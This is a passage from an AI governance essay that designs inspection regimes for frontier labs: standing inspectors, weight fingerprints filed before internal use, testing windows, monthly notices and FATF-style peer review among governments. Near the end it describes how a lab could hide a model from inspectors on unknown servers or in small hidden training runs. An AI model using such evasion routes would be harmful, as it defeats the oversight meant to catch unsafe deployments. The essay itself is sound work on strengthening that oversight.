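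Other measures give a slower pace. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) puts the median time between benchmark advances at 2.6 to 4.8 months for the leading labs, with an overall mean of 3.4 months. At that rate a lab would advance about 21 times in six years, so 24 is a fair estimate for large steps but too low if smaller ones matter.

The promises that inspectors check also change between visits. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected every public version of the safety frameworks of twelve developers. Anthropic had published nine, xAI five and Google DeepMind four. Zhu compared 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. The developers' own accounts did not clearly identify 64% of the material changes, and didn't mention 30% at all. Developers left 70% of weakened commitments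 unexplained, against 52% of strengthened ones.

The exact percentages deserve some caution, because a language model did the first round of coding, models ran all the reliability checks, and Zhu personally decided about a third of the cases. The general finding is easy to believe, though, and it suggests that a lab should have to list every commitment it changes, as Zhu also recommends, and that inspectors should judge each decision against the commitments in force on the day of the decision. Shared thresholds would also help, because a lab can't quietly rewrite them.

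Readers need to know how old the latest published findings usually are. If visits are *T* months apart and a report takes *L* months to publish, the findings are *L* months old when they appear and *T* + *L* months old when the next report replaces them, so their average age is *L* + *T*/2 months.

| Arrangement | Changes between visits or notices, at one per quarter | Average age of the latest findings |
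|---|---|---|
| Every six years, 35 weeks to publish | 24 | 44 months |
| Every year, 35 weeks to publish | 4 | 14 months |
| Every year, 5 weeks to publish | 4 | 7 months |
| Standing team, monthly notice, 2 weeks to publish | Usually none | 1 month |

More frequent visits help most at first. After that, the time spent writing and arguing over the report matters more.

### Standing inspectors, triggered visits and short notices

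Inspectors can easily miss a short lapse. Suppose a lab lets staff use a dangerous model without working safeguards for 60 days and then fixes the problem. A three-week visit overlaps with those 60 days only if the lapse starts within an 81-day window. The chance of an overlap is 22% with yearly visits and 4% with visits every six years. Inspectors could still find the lapse afterwards in the records, if the lab kept them.

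A standing team doesn't depend on luck in this way, but it risks losing its independence, because people who share an office and a canteen with the staff for years may start to see things as the staff do. Huo reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that doubts about evaluators' independence are already common. Inspectors could serve two-year terms, and Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between labs and auditors. Five teams of five would then need 12 or 13 new inspectors a year, none of whom could have come recently from a lab. The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body, acknowledges that few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, so a strict rotation might leave posts empty. Three-year terms would cut the need to eight or nine recruits a year, but inspectors would have longer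 to grow close to the staff.

Triggered visits send inspectors where something has just changed. An incident is the easiest trigger to define. A new capability is harder, because someone has to notice it first, and that will nearly always be the lab. Release to the public would be a clear trigger, but a late one. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton uses METR's data to show that between late February and late September 2026, the models Anthropic's employees could use were on average clearly ahead of the ones it sold. In Gioino's *'We can't trust them completely'* (2026), AI researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning also say that labs have often not put safeguards in place for internal use.

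A proposal from November would therefore make internal use the trigger. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) sets out a version in which a developer files a fingerprint of the model with an auditor. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the model's exact weights, so it changes if anyone alters the model. For a fixed number of days after filing, starting at 10 and perhaps rising to 90, the lab may use the model only for safety testing. The rule covers any family of models with a version substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait, and a developer that wrongly claims an exemption faces a penalty. An auditor could end the wait early in an emergency, for example if the model is needed to contain another model that is already causing harm.

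Ten days is a short time for testing. Outside testers got one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the EU's code of practice calls for at least 20 business days for most models. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains that testers with one to three weeks can often find only obvious problems, because they have no time to design new tests, build the tools that would draw out a model's full abilities or repeat tests that failed. Longer tests take more of the lab's staff time and may delay the release. The lab may also keep changing the model, so the version it releases differs from the one the testers studied.

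With a new model every 55 days, a standing team that tested each one for 20 business days would spend about 132 of its 220 working days a year on tests, leaving 88 for safeguards, incidents and records. The team could save time by giving minor updates a week and larger ones the full 20 days. It could also concentrate on repeating the lab's own tests where the result was surprising or close to a threshold, which the Frontier Model Forum describes as the more common practice. Either choice would mean testing models that look ordinary less thoroughly.

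An inspectorate could publish a one-page public notice on each lab every month, so that readers don't have to wait for the yearly report to learn what a visit found. The notice would list the models the team tested, any serious findings and anything the lab refused to show. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review of the evidence, came out in January 2025 and needed two updates that October and November because yearly publication was too slow. Monthly notices leave little time for checking or for the lab to dispute the findings, so some will be wrong. They should be marked "provisional" and give no grade. The three reviewers would still check the yearly report, and the lab would still reply to it.

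The design for five labs has a standing team of five at each lab, a fingerprint for every substantially more capable model before staff use it, and tests lasting one to four weeks. Inspectors also visit after incidents and publish monthly notices and a yearly graded report. A panel without ties to any lab settles disputed grades, and the escalation ladder then applies.

### Three governments reviewing each other's supervisors

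With the same staffing, three governments would need to fill 24 assignments a round, eight each. But under FATF's rule on reviewers, all five inspectors would come from one government and all three reviewers from the other, so a single ally or rival would write the whole report. A better team would have one inspector from each of the other two governments, two from countries without a frontier lab and one permanent staff member. All three reviewers would also come from countries without a frontier lab. Those countries would fill 15 of the 24 assignments, so the scheme would have to train their experts and probably pay them.

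A full review every two years, with three months to publish, would work better for laws and regulators than for labs. FATF's current method saves work by re-examining only the Recommendations where the country's rules or FATF's standard has changed. It still reviews results in full each time, and an AI scheme should do the same.

| Subject | What peers could check |
|---|---|
| Laws | Which developers and models they cover, whether they cover internal use, and whether a lab must list the commitments it changes |
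| The supervisor's powers | Whether it can demand records, enter a lab and stop a model, and when it last did each |
| Its test records | Dates of tests against dates of first use, for models that the peers choose from a complete list, plus repeats of a few tests |
| Handling of incidents | When the lab told the supervisor, when the supervisor told other governments, and what changed afterwards |

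The American interventions of 2026 would make good test cases. The government asked Anthropic to restrict two models because of their hacking ability, and later asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to trusted partners while officials assessed its capabilities. Peers could ask which tests the officials ran, how long they took, who decided to lift the limits and whether officials would have restricted another company's model that had the same results.

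Peers would also have to meet officials outside the national government. Singer, Bateman and colleagues argue in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that the way California implements its frontier AI law will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad, so a review of the federal government alone would miss a lot. FATF has a rule for a similar problem: when a country belongs to a body that makes some of its rules, such as the European Union, the country must supply the relevant information and help assessors meet that body's officials. An AI scheme could apply this rule to states and provinces.

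Two other FATF practices would carry over easily. Seven months before a visit, FATF invites its members to comment on how well the country has cooperated with them, and lets the country respond. For AI, other governments could say whether they heard about a serious incident from the country's supervisor or from the news. FATF's assessors can also meet companies without an official present. A lab might then mention that its supervisor has never asked for a test record, though a lab that likes a lax supervisor has an incentive not to.

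Secret state projects would stay out of reach, and each report should state that it doesn't cover them.

Undeclared training by a company is slightly different, because the supervisor could in principle discover it. Peers can ask whether the supervisor keeps a list of large data centres and compares the computing power they use with the training that labs have declared. If it doesn't, they can report that. They would be very unlikely to find the hidden training, since the supervisor's files contain only what it knows.

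### Following one lapse through both designs

Suppose that on 1 March a lab gives 2,000 employees a new model that has crossed a shared danger threshold, although the matching safeguards don't work yet. The lab hasn't filed a fingerprint, and on 30 April it withdraws the model and tells nobody.

FATF's calendar would almost certainly be too slow here. Even if the inspectors arrived on 1 March and found the problem on the first day, they would leave around 22 March, the plenary would meet in mid-October and the report would come out in late November. The lab would probably have released four more models by then.

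| Question | Five labs with standing inspectors | Three governments with reviews every two years |
|---|---|---|
| Would anyone find it? | Probably within a week or two, if the model runs on systems the team can see | Only if the supervisor has a record of it; peers are more likely to find that the supervisor misses such things |
| Would they report it? | Probably, since neither the lab nor its rivals employ the inspectors | Less certain, because some inspectors work for governments with other business to protect |
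| Would the finding be public? | Yes, in a short notice by late March, without trade secrets | Yes, after about three months, if no single friend can block the report |
| Would anyone be punished? | The lab faces publicity and lost customers; a ban on its next model needs a law | The supervisor faces criticism; other governments could demand extra checks on models from that country |
| Would it be in time? | Yes for the next model, and perhaps for this one | Not for this model, and probably not for the next several |

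The lab design depends most on the first answer. The team would compare the fingerprints the lab has filed with the models its servers are running, and would notice any model without a fingerprint. A lab that wanted to hide a model could run it on servers the team doesn't know about. The team could check the lab's chip purchases and cloud bills against the computing power it can account for, but a small hidden project would fall within the margin of error. Running a model takes much less computing power than training it, so the team would have a better chance of noticing the training. The design should therefore work against carelessness and haste, but less well against a lab that plans to deceive.

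Punishment is the next weakest part. Under a contract alone, the inspectors could publish on 22 March and the lab could keep the model running until the end of April. If a supervisor had emergency powers, the inspectors would call the supervisor when they found the problem, and it could restrict the model that day.

For the governments, the lapse matters mainly as evidence about the supervisor. If visits are two years apart, the next one comes a year after the lapse on average, and drafting takes another three months, so the report comes out 15 months after the lapse. About eight more models would have appeared by then. But a supervisor that overlooked this lapse has probably overlooked others, and a weak supervisor changes more slowly than a model does, so a finding about it would still be useful.

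The governments could act sooner if each had to tell the others about a serious incident within, say, 30 days. If the supervisor learned of the lapse in May, the other two governments would know by the end of June and could ask the lab about its next model before allowing it into their markets. This works only if the supervisor finds out about the lapse and reports it, even though it happened under its own supervision. Peers should therefore check its reports against what foreign governments, researchers and the lab's own inspectors had found.
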